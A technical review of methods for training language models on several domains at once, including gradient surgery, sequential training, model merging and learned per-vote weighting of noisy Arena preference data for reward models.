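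The domains also differ. Maths, code and science all require long chains of reasoning, so they may share more of what the model needs to learn. The extensive fine-tuning in *To Mix or To Merge* could also have helped by teaching the model the basics of every domain beforehand, but Yang and colleagues saw gains from the same base model without that fine-tuning. Their largest gain, in logic, is uncertain because they report the logic specialist's accuracy as 88.1% in the final comparison but 97.7% in the training records. The mixed model scored 95.4%, so it may not have improved on the specialist.

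None of the six papers changed one of these factors while holding the rest fixed. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same prompts, replacing the chat domain's reward model with a checkable task in one run.

### Removing the conflict from the gradients

If opposing gradients cause the losses, a developer can alter them before each update. Gradient surgery, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes only the part of each task's gradient that works against another task. With two tasks, it works like this:

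1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss separately. Call them g and h.
2. Calculate the dot product g · h. If it is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient the part that lies along the other. For g, this gives g′ = g − [(g · h)/(h · h)] h, and h′ swaps the roles of g and h.
4. Add g′ and h′, and use the total to update the model.

In the earlier example, with g = (1, 0) for task A and h = (−0.8, 0.6) for task B, the dot product is −0.8 and both gradients have length 1. The adjusted gradients are

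g′ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

h′ = (−0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6).

Now g′ is at right angles to h, so a small step along g′ leaves B's loss unchanged, and a small step along h′ likewise leaves A's loss unchanged. The average of g′ and h′ is (0.18, 0.54). A step in the opposite direction lowers each loss by 0.18 times the step size, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary average.

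The ordinary average, (0.1, 0.3), points in the same direction as the result of surgery. The apparent improvement comes only from making the step 1.8 times as long, which a higher learning rate would also do. Surgery lengthens the step without changing its direction whenever two conflicting gradients have equal length.

Surgery changes the direction when the lengths differ. If h is three times as long, at (−2.4, 1.8), g′ is still (0.36, 0.48), but h′ becomes (0, 1.8).

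| Gradients | Method | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Ordinary average | −0.10η | −0.10η |
| | Surgery | −0.18η | −0.18η |
| B's three times as long | Ordinary average | +0.70η | −3.30η |
| | Surgery | −0.18η | −1.62η |

When the gradients have unequal lengths, surgery makes A improve slightly instead of getting worse, and roughly halves B's progress. On the same gradients, MORE, the reweighting method that Zeng and colleagues used for reward models, would lower both losses by 0.22 times the step size. Compared with MORE, surgery therefore reduces A's gain by slightly less than a fifth and makes B improve about seven times as fast.

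With two tasks, a small enough step after gradient surgery never raises either loss. This guarantee can fail with three tasks because the method compares each gradient with the others one at a time, in random order, and an adjustment that removes a conflict with one task can create a conflict with another.

Gradient surgery also does little when two gradients are almost at right angles. If their cosine is −0.05, the part it removes is only 5% as long as the original gradient. Ding and colleagues found that the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout mixed training, yet the mixed model performed worse than both specialists.

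### Surgery on each module

Two tasks' gradients can conflict in parts of the network even when their cosine over the whole network is near zero, because the overall dot product is the sum of the dot products for each part. If the dot product is −0.8 in one part and +1.0 in another, the total is +0.2, so ordinary surgery does nothing. If the second were +0.5, the total would be −0.3, and ordinary surgery would alter the gradients everywhere, including where the tasks agreed.

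Cai and colleagues therefore apply the four steps to each module separately. A module is a component of one layer, such as the attention block, which moves information between words, or the feed-forward block, which processes each word's representation. In both examples, modular surgery would adjust the gradients in the first part and leave those in the second unchanged. The method has to store a separate gradient for every task, but the extra calculation took only about 163 seconds in a 30-hour training run.

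They tested the method on a Qwen and a Llama model. The figures below are averages across 11 tests, including some tests of general knowledge and logic that the training didn't cover.

| Base model | Domains | Plain mixing | Surgery on whole network | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| | Maths, chat, instruction following | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
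| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| | Maths, chat, instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

Modular surgery had the highest average in every row. With two domains, it improved on plain mixing by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama. But about two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from AlpacaEval, where plain mixing had done badly. Adding instruction-following data without surgery raised Qwen's average almost as much, and with that data included, surgery added only 0.4 points. The evidence for surgery is stronger for Llama, where the gain grew to 5.3 points with three domains.

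Other teams' results with modular surgery are mixed. In the CARE-RL experiments, it raised a Qwen3-4B model's average score from 47.8 to 49.3. Lin and colleagues tested it on two larger Qwen models across four domains. It raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average from 43.0 to 45.6 but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 35.1 to 32.7. Code scores account for both changes. Compared with plain mixing, modular surgery raised the larger model's code score by 12.6 points and lowered the smaller one's by 12.4, to about half its score before any of this training.

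Lin and colleagues also question whether gradients at a single step are the right thing to measure. In short experiments, they applied one maths update to a model, then one chat update, and measured how much the second update damaged the model's maths. The damage was only weakly related to how well the two gradients had agreed beforehand. It was more closely related to how far the chat update raised the probabilities of words that the maths update had just lowered, although that correlation was still modest at 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69.

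The paper's own method gives one domain extra weight at each step. Within that domain, it discourages the model from restoring the probability of tokens that the previous step made less likely. It averaged 48.2 with the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.6 for modular surgery. With the smaller model it averaged 37.4, only slightly above the 37.0 from plain mixing with a weak penalty for differing from the starting model. A developer may want to try that penalty first, since it's much simpler.

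### Training on one domain after another

A developer can avoid conflicts within a batch by training on the domains one at a time. Each stage can then have its own settings, but later stages may undo what the model learned in earlier ones.

Some skills benefit much more than others from training on other skills. Yang and colleagues found that maths accuracy rose by 26 points after maths training, and by 18 to 24 points after training on science, logic or puzzles alone. Logic accuracy rose by 77 points after logic training and by no more than 13 after training on anything else. They suggest that the base model had already seen a lot of maths, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had learned.

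They then trained models on pairs of domains, one after the other. The model trained on maths and then science scored 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science, slightly better than the specialist in each. The model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% on maths and 25.4% on science. With three domains, the difference between the best and worst orders was 13 points on average.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
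|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

(The averages come from the rows, because one of the printed averages doesn't match its row.)

Forgetting can't fully explain the last row. Logic came last in that order, so no later stage could overwrite it, yet the model scored 24 points below the logic specialist. The earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn. Cai and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect, which they call rigidity. A Qwen model trained on maths and then chat scored only 38.3 on chat, compared with 47.9 for the chat specialist. Its responses to chat prompts were also less varied during training, which gives GRPO less to learn from.

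A training order that works for one model may fail badly on another. Cai and colleagues recommend putting chat before maths, which gave slightly better results with Qwen in both domains. With Llama, the same order gave a chat score of −0.1, compared with 31.0 when chat came second. (One of the chat tests allows negative scores.) Adding a third stage of instruction following made the results even less predictable. A Qwen model trained on chat, then maths, then instruction following scored 59.9 on maths, but one trained with the first two stages swapped scored 0.9. Ordinary forgetting is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the model may have stopped giving its answers in a form that the test accepts.

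Losses are usually more gradual. Zhang and colleagues tested a Qwen3-4B model after each of three stages.

| Checkpoint | Maths | Chat | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| After instruction following | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| After chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| After maths | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| Separate specialists | 61.7 | 45.1 | 38.6 |

Instruction following fell from 38.6 to 36.7 over the two later stages, losing about a fifth of its earlier gain. Chat training also lowered the maths score by 4.6 points, but this did no lasting harm because maths training came next. The final maths score was slightly above the maths specialist's.

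The proposed remedy, CARE-RL, extends the idea behind gradient surgery from one batch to successive stages. After each stage, it records the main directions in which the parameters moved. In later stages, it multiplies the part of an update that continues in one of those directions by 1.2 and the part that goes against it by 0.2. For example, if an earlier stage moved the parameters along (1, 0), a later update of (−0.8, 0.6) would become (−0.16, 0.6). With this scaling, the final scores were 62.9 on maths, 46.9 on chat and 38.1 on instruction following. Some of the improvement came from a better AI judge for chat, which alone gave scores of 62.0, 45.0 and 37.0.

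The baselines in *CARE-RL* warrant some caution because its results for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, include several figures that are identical to those of Cai and colleagues but reported for different tests. For example, both papers contain the sequence 35.7, 35.4 and 43.9, but 35.4 is an AlpacaEval score in one and a creative-writing score in the other. The Qwen3-4B results above don't show this overlap.

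### Merging specialists

Another option is to merge separately trained specialists. They must start from the same model, so that each parameter has the same role in all of them. The simplest method averages their parameters. Suppose five specialists changed a parameter by +0.5, +0.3, −0.2, +0.01 and +0.01. The average change is about 0.12, much smaller than the changes the first two specialists needed.

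Task arithmetic instead adds the changes, usually after multiplying them by some factor. A method called Ties drops the smallest changes, finds which sign has the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. In this example, it would drop the two changes of 0.01, choose the positive sign, and average 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.4.

*To Mix or To Merge* compares these methods with mixed training and distillation. The table gives average scores on nine tests. The processor time for merging is the time needed to train the specialists.

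| Method | Average score | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists, each on its own domain | 60.2 | 15,779 |
| Simple average | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 | 15,779 |
| Ties | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |
| Mixed training | 61.2 | 10,051 |

Every method of making one model except the simple average did about as well as the specialists. Mixed training took 58% as much computation as distillation. When the specialists trained for only 200 steps each, so that their total matched the mixed model's 1,000, the model combined from them averaged 57.0, more than 4 points behind mixed training. A developer with no specialists and limited computation would therefore do better to use mixed training, while one who already has good specialists can merge them with very little extra computation.

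Domains still compete after merging. Combining the maths and code specialists with Ties raised the two maths scores by 2.6 and 2.0 points but lowered the two code scores by 4.6 and 1.7. Simple averaging can also nearly erase a skill. Cai and colleagues' averaged model scored 59.6 on maths but only 6.9 on chat.

Mixed training may make a model worse at checking its own reasoning, which ordinary tests miss. *To Mix or To Merge* also had each model check its own work, once from the final answer and once from the reasoning alone. The mixed model scored 58.1 at checking its reasoning, compared with 82.3 for a merged model and 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning. It checked final answers at least as well as the model before reinforcement learning. Each model judged its own responses, so the models were not tested on the same material, and any verdict in the wrong format counted as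 a rejection. Even so, the 25-point drop is a good reason to test a mixed model's judgement before using it to grade other answers.

### Reversing a few harmful changes

A developer whose model has lost a skill may be able to recover it without restarting training. Ding and colleagues trained a Qwen model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score reached 66.5 after the maths stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing.

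The gradients had given little warning, and a formula in their paper helps to explain why. Let δ be the change that later training makes to the parameters. The resulting change in the maths loss is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the maths loss at the end of the maths stage, and H describes how sharply that loss curves along the way. By the end of the maths stage, g is close to zero, so the first term is small for any later update. The damage depends mostly on curvature. Moving one parameter by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss if the curvature in that direction is 2, but adds 1 if the curvature is 200. A small change in a sensitive direction can therefore do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

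The measurements partly support this explanation. At the end of the maths stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the suspected direction as in random directions. But by the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature in that direction had become negative.

To find the harmful changes, Ding and colleagues looked for neurons that were very active in both domains and that question-answering training had changed a lot, in the opposite direction from maths training. They reset those neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage, with no further training. Resetting 1.3% of the network recovered 20% of the lost maths accuracy, while resetting the same amount at random made maths slightly worse. Resetting a broader 9.8%, including parts of the attention blocks, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points, out of the 1.8 that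 the stage had added.

A short period of extra maths training after all four stages worked better. It raised the maths score from 57.7 to 66.0, close to the specialist's 66.8. The creative writing score fell by 0.6 points, and the scores for code and question answering rose slightly.

| Training | Maths | Code | Question answering | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |
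| Mixed | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
| In sequence | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| In sequence, then all four again | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| In sequence, then maths again | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

Each result comes from a single training run, so the lead of 0.6 points over repeating all four domains could easily be chance. The recovery in maths is much larger and suggests that later training had made the skill harder to use without erasing it. A model from Microsoft's Phi family showed a similar but smaller loss and recovery. To use either repair, a developer has to notice the loss, which requires testing every earlier skill after each stage. Resetting neurons also requires a copy of the model saved before the loss.

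## Weighting votes from people, bots and AI judges

MORE learns one weight per dataset and RM-OPD sets one per domain, so neither can separate good judgements from bad ones within a single source. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns a weight for every comparison. It tests the method on votes from Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' answers.

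Anyone can vote on Arena, so some votes are careless and some are attempts to cheat. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that poor-quality votes can corrupt such a site's rankings even when they make up only 10% of the total. In a simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, an attacker needed only about a thousand votes to move a chosen chatbot up or down. Arena has since added defences, and it flags votes that seem to come from bots or manipulators.

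| Data | Number of comparisons | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by Arena's visitors | 155,577 | Training |
| Votes that Arena flagged as bots or adversarial | 10,000 | Training |
| Labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, on the visitors' pairs | 155,577 | Training |
| Expert: Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts | 3,000 and 547 | Target and test |
| STEM: maths, science and code comparisons from other datasets | 6,796 and 6,796 | Target and test |

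Gemini agreed with the visitors on 68.1% of pairs. The STEM labels come from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness.

### Learning a weight for each vote

Each training example i has a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its Bradley–Terry loss. The developer wants the weights that

minimise L′(θ(w)), with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where θ(w) stands for the parameters that training with weights w produces, and L′ is the resulting model's average loss on the target set. The target pairs choose the weights but don't train the reward model directly.

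Retraining the model once for every vote, to see what a small change in its weight does, would be hopelessly slow. Calculus gives the answer for all the votes together. For a single training step of size η,

change in L′ per unit of weight on example i = −η (g′ · gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss and g′ is the gradient of the target loss after the step. This is the dot product that measures conflict between tasks, applied to one vote. With a step size of 0.1, a vote with a dot product of 0.5 lowers the target loss by 0.05 per unit of weight and should count for more. One with a dot product of −0.8 raises it by 0.08 and should count for less.

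A vote also affects every later step, because it changes the parameters from which those steps start. Driss and colleagues therefore differentiate through a long stretch of training. They call the result a metagradient. In most of their experiments, the procedure was:

1. Give every vote a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on a tenth of the data.
3. Compute how each weight in that tenth affected the target loss.
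4. Raise the weights that helped and lower those that hurt, stopping at zero.
5. Continue with the next tenth. After a full pass, reset the reward model, keep the weights and start again.

Ten passes update the weights 100 times and take as many steps as ten training runs, plus the computation for the metagradients. Waiting for a complete run before each update would take 100 runs. Updating after every step was much less effective. With a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters and about 77,000 votes, the method needed 58 hours of processor time to do at least as well as every tested alternative that used less.

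The weights can also overfit. There were 155,577 weights and only 3,000 Expert pairs to guide them. The first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse. Driss and colleagues used another 100 examples to decide when to stop.

### What weighting recovered

The experiments report loss rather than accuracy. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693, so an unweighted loss of 0.663 on STEM is barely better than chance.

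| Training data | Target | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human votes | STEM | 0.663 | 0.557 |
| Human votes, samples of several sizes | Expert | Higher loss | Lower loss at every size |
| Human votes with 10,000 flagged votes | Expert | Can be worse than human votes alone, especially when these are few | Damage repaired in almost every mixture |
| 45,000 human votes | Expert | Best of the three unweighted sets | Slightly ahead of Gemini's labels |
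| 110,000 Gemini labels | Expert | Worst of the three | Much closer to human votes |
| Both of the above | Expert | Better than Gemini's labels alone, no better than human votes alone | Best result |

Weighting mostly repaired the damage from bots, and with it, combining human votes and AI labels worked better than using either alone. A developer who already knows which votes are from bots can get the first benefit by deleting them. Without weights, dropping Gemini's labels was also the best choice, but it would have discarded information that weighting could use.

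We can't tell how many more pairs the weighted models ranked correctly, because loss also falls when a model becomes less confident about the pairs it gets wrong. The Expert test set has only 547 pairs, so an accuracy measured on it would have a standard error of about 2 points.

Driss and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that chose weights to make the reward model's average scores rank chatbots in the same order as Arena's leaderboard. Shrinking all the scores would leave that order unchanged, so lower confidence can't explain an improvement. Across nine tests on chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) rose from 0.83 without weights to 0.95 with them. In an earlier test, training the reward model directly on the ranking gave only 0.325, compared with 0.541 for ordinary training and 0.625 for weights chosen to match the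 ranking. The leaderboard is an imperfect standard, though. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model.

The weighted models also had an advantage over the unweighted ones because they used thousands of high-quality target pairs. To check this, the researchers took about 33,000 human votes and a fixed number of STEM pairs. They either added all the STEM pairs to the training data or kept 250 as a target set and added the rest. Keeping 250 back gave the lower test loss for every number of STEM pairs they tried. This is the most useful result for a developer with a few thousand good labels, because it suggests that a small target set helps more than training on the same pairs. However, the comparisons don't include a specialist trained on STEM pairs alone, so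 they don't show whether the weighted pool overcame negative transfer in the strict sense.

### Keeping only the most useful votes

A simpler method scores each vote by its estimated effect on the target loss and keeps only the best votes. Driss and colleagues compared three ways of computing the scores, training on all 155,577 human votes with STEM as the target. In the full pool, 40.3% of votes favoured the shorter response.

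| Scoring method | Loss, keeping 10% | Loss, keeping 90% | Kept votes that favour the shorter response, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |

Learned weights reached a loss of 0.578 in this comparison, about 15% lower than without weighting. They also beat the best selection method on three other training pools, by 0.025 to 0.033.

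Keeping only a tenth of the votes produced losses far above 0.693, the loss of a model that can't tell responses apart. The researchers suggest that the reward models learned to use length as a shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, because influence functions gave the highest loss even though they had a much smaller bias towards short responses than TracIn. Repetition may have contributed, since each kept vote appeared ten times to match the original number of votes.

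### From half a billion parameters to seven

Separate weights are useless for new votes. Driss and colleagues therefore also trained a rule that computes a weight from the text. A fixed model turns the prompt and the two responses into 4,608 numbers, and the rule combines them as

weight = log(1 + e^s), where s = a · (the 4,608 numbers) + b.

The rule has 4,609 adjustable values, regardless of the number of votes. It gives a weight of 2.13 when the score s is 2, and 0.13 when s is −2. On about 45,000 votes, it did about as well as separate weights.

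The rule adds up separate contributions from the prompt and each response, so it can't detect whether a response answers its prompt. Its success suggests that the benefit comes more from favouring certain topics and styles than from spotting individual bad votes.

Both kinds of weight, learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, also lowered the loss of reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The rule still helped when applied to the full set of human votes, most of which were not used to learn it. The larger models needed no further metagradients, so a developer can learn the weights once, on a small model. But the mixture used for the 3B and 7B models included 5,000 STEM pairs, and the target was STEM, so simply giving those pairs more weight might have achieved part of the gain. The 7B model is also small by current standards.

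### Choosing datasets

Before anyone learned weights at this scale, developers mostly chose among whole datasets. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on 14 preference datasets in turn. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Comparisons | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
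| None | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Anthropic | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on Arena's votes improved instruction following but badly damaged safety, which Ivison and colleagues attribute to volunteers preferring more toxic answers. Removing bot votes would not fix this if real visitors cast the votes for toxic answers. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled on separate criteria, performed best with about an eighth as many comparisons as StackExchange.

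They also trained one reward model on six pooled datasets. At 13 billion parameters, it scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for a model trained on UltraFeedback alone. But a language model trained on the pooled model's scores did slightly worse, averaging 61.6 instead of 62.2. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, pooling lowered the language model's average from 62.8 to 61.8. The language models were trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, which may have favoured the reward model trained only on that dataset. Even so, a reward model's higher benchmark score did not guarantee a better language model.

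*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured datasets by size, resistance to wrong labels, and how different the two responses in a pair are. More data often didn't improve results on RewardBench, where 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF could beat 140,000 from Anthropic. Choosing pairs with dissimilar responses made a clear difference only for the smallest model, which had 350 million parameters.

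Their result on wrong labels helps to explain why bots are a different problem from careless people. If a fraction f of labels is flipped at random, a response that people prefer with probability p wins with probability

f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f = 0.3 and p = 0.8, this is 0.62. The better response still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen, Sharma and Qin call all four datasets they examined "extremely noise invariant", because models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept 79% to 95% of their accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model that had been 70% accurate would drop to 55%, which is close to guessing. Someone who always votes for the same chatbot makes errors in one direction, and more such votes would not average them out.

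### Filtering pairs

Later work has mostly selected individual examples rather than whole datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) built a mixture called UltraMix from five datasets. The first filter kept well-written prompts where a reward model agreed with the label and scored the chosen response highly. A Llama model trained on the result averaged 54.2, against 54.0 for the best single dataset, but did worse on code and instruction following. Adding back 20,000 pairs for those skills raised the average to 56.0, and the final mixture was still 30% smaller than the best single dataset.

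UltraMix beat the best single dataset on average with all eight models tested. However, the researchers adjusted the recipe after seeing results on the same benchmarks, which may have inflated the final scores. Models trained only on the code dataset still did better at code, scoring 70.7 against UltraMix's 69.1 on one test with Llama and 84.5 against 82.3 with Qwen.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean a dataset. The most reliable method scored each pair of responses with six public reward models and removed the pair if most of the models scored the rejected response higher. The table shows how another reward model scored the answers of a Llama model trained on the cleaned data.

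| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, remove | Committee, flip label | Single AI judge, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

Committee removal was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. Flipping labels often did harm. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, which relabeling could not fix. Across five base models, committee removal always helped on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data but only half the time on the other two datasets. The reward model that scored the answers may also tend to rate the same kinds of answers highly as the six committee models do, which would exaggerate the benefit.

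Learning a few weights may give much of the benefit of learning many. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts weights to lower the loss on trusted comparisons, but in practice it learns one weight for each of five datasets. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose to 90.2%, from 85.3% for an ordinary model that also had the trusted comparisons in its training data. An epoch took 3.5 hours instead of 2.4. Nobody has compared this method directly with learning a weight per vote, so a developer whose sources differ clearly in quality could reasonably try the simpler per-dataset weights first.

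Another option is to improve the labels before training. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues train a router that sends each comparison to either a person or a language model, and they report better annotation quality.

### Whose votes the target set favours

The main objection to learned weights is that whoever picks the target set also decides whose judgements count. This is mostly harmless for STEM, because a vote for a wrong proof is an error. The Expert set is harder to defend as a standard because, although Arena selected it for its sophisticated prompts, the labels are still visitors' preferences, including their tastes in length and tone.

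Suppose two equally large groups of voters prefer opposite responses, and 80% of the votes in the target set come from the first group and 20% from the second. The target loss is lowest when the weighted training votes also split 80 to 20, so each vote from the second group should count a quarter as much as one from the first. If the target set has no votes from the second group, that group's training votes should get zero weight.

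Driss and colleagues prove a theorem for a linear model and an idealised version of the method that finds the best possible subset of the training data. As the conflicting labels move further from the target's labels, the chance of keeping even one of them becomes exponentially small in the size of the dataset. The paper presents this as a way to filter out corruption, but the proof uses only the labels' disagreement with the target set, so it also applies to a minority's sincere preferences.

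Filters have the same weakness. A committee of reward models removes votes that conflict with the preferences those models have learned. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a true answer for each pair, they can't measure how many valid votes a filter removes. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* finds that the easiest 20% of pairs, those with the largest gap in reward, are often enough for training. Keeping only those pairs could also remove questions on which people reasonably differ. Even purely random errors are hard to isolate when they are common. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), learned weights separated correct from flipped labels fairly well at 20% and 30% noise, but overlapped more at 40%.

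Ordinary pooling also favours some people over others, since it gives the most influence to whoever votes most. Weighting lets a developer correct this. If one group casts ten times as many votes as another, a target set with equal numbers from both would push the weight of each vote from the smaller group towards ten times that of a vote from the larger group. The reward model would still give each response a single score, which can't suit both groups where they disagree.

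A developer can check for this kind of loss before using the weights. Driss and colleagues plotted the weights of flagged and human votes separately and found that the weights of flagged votes fell during training. The same plot for voters in different languages or age groups would show whose votes the method had discounted, if the dataset records those attributes.
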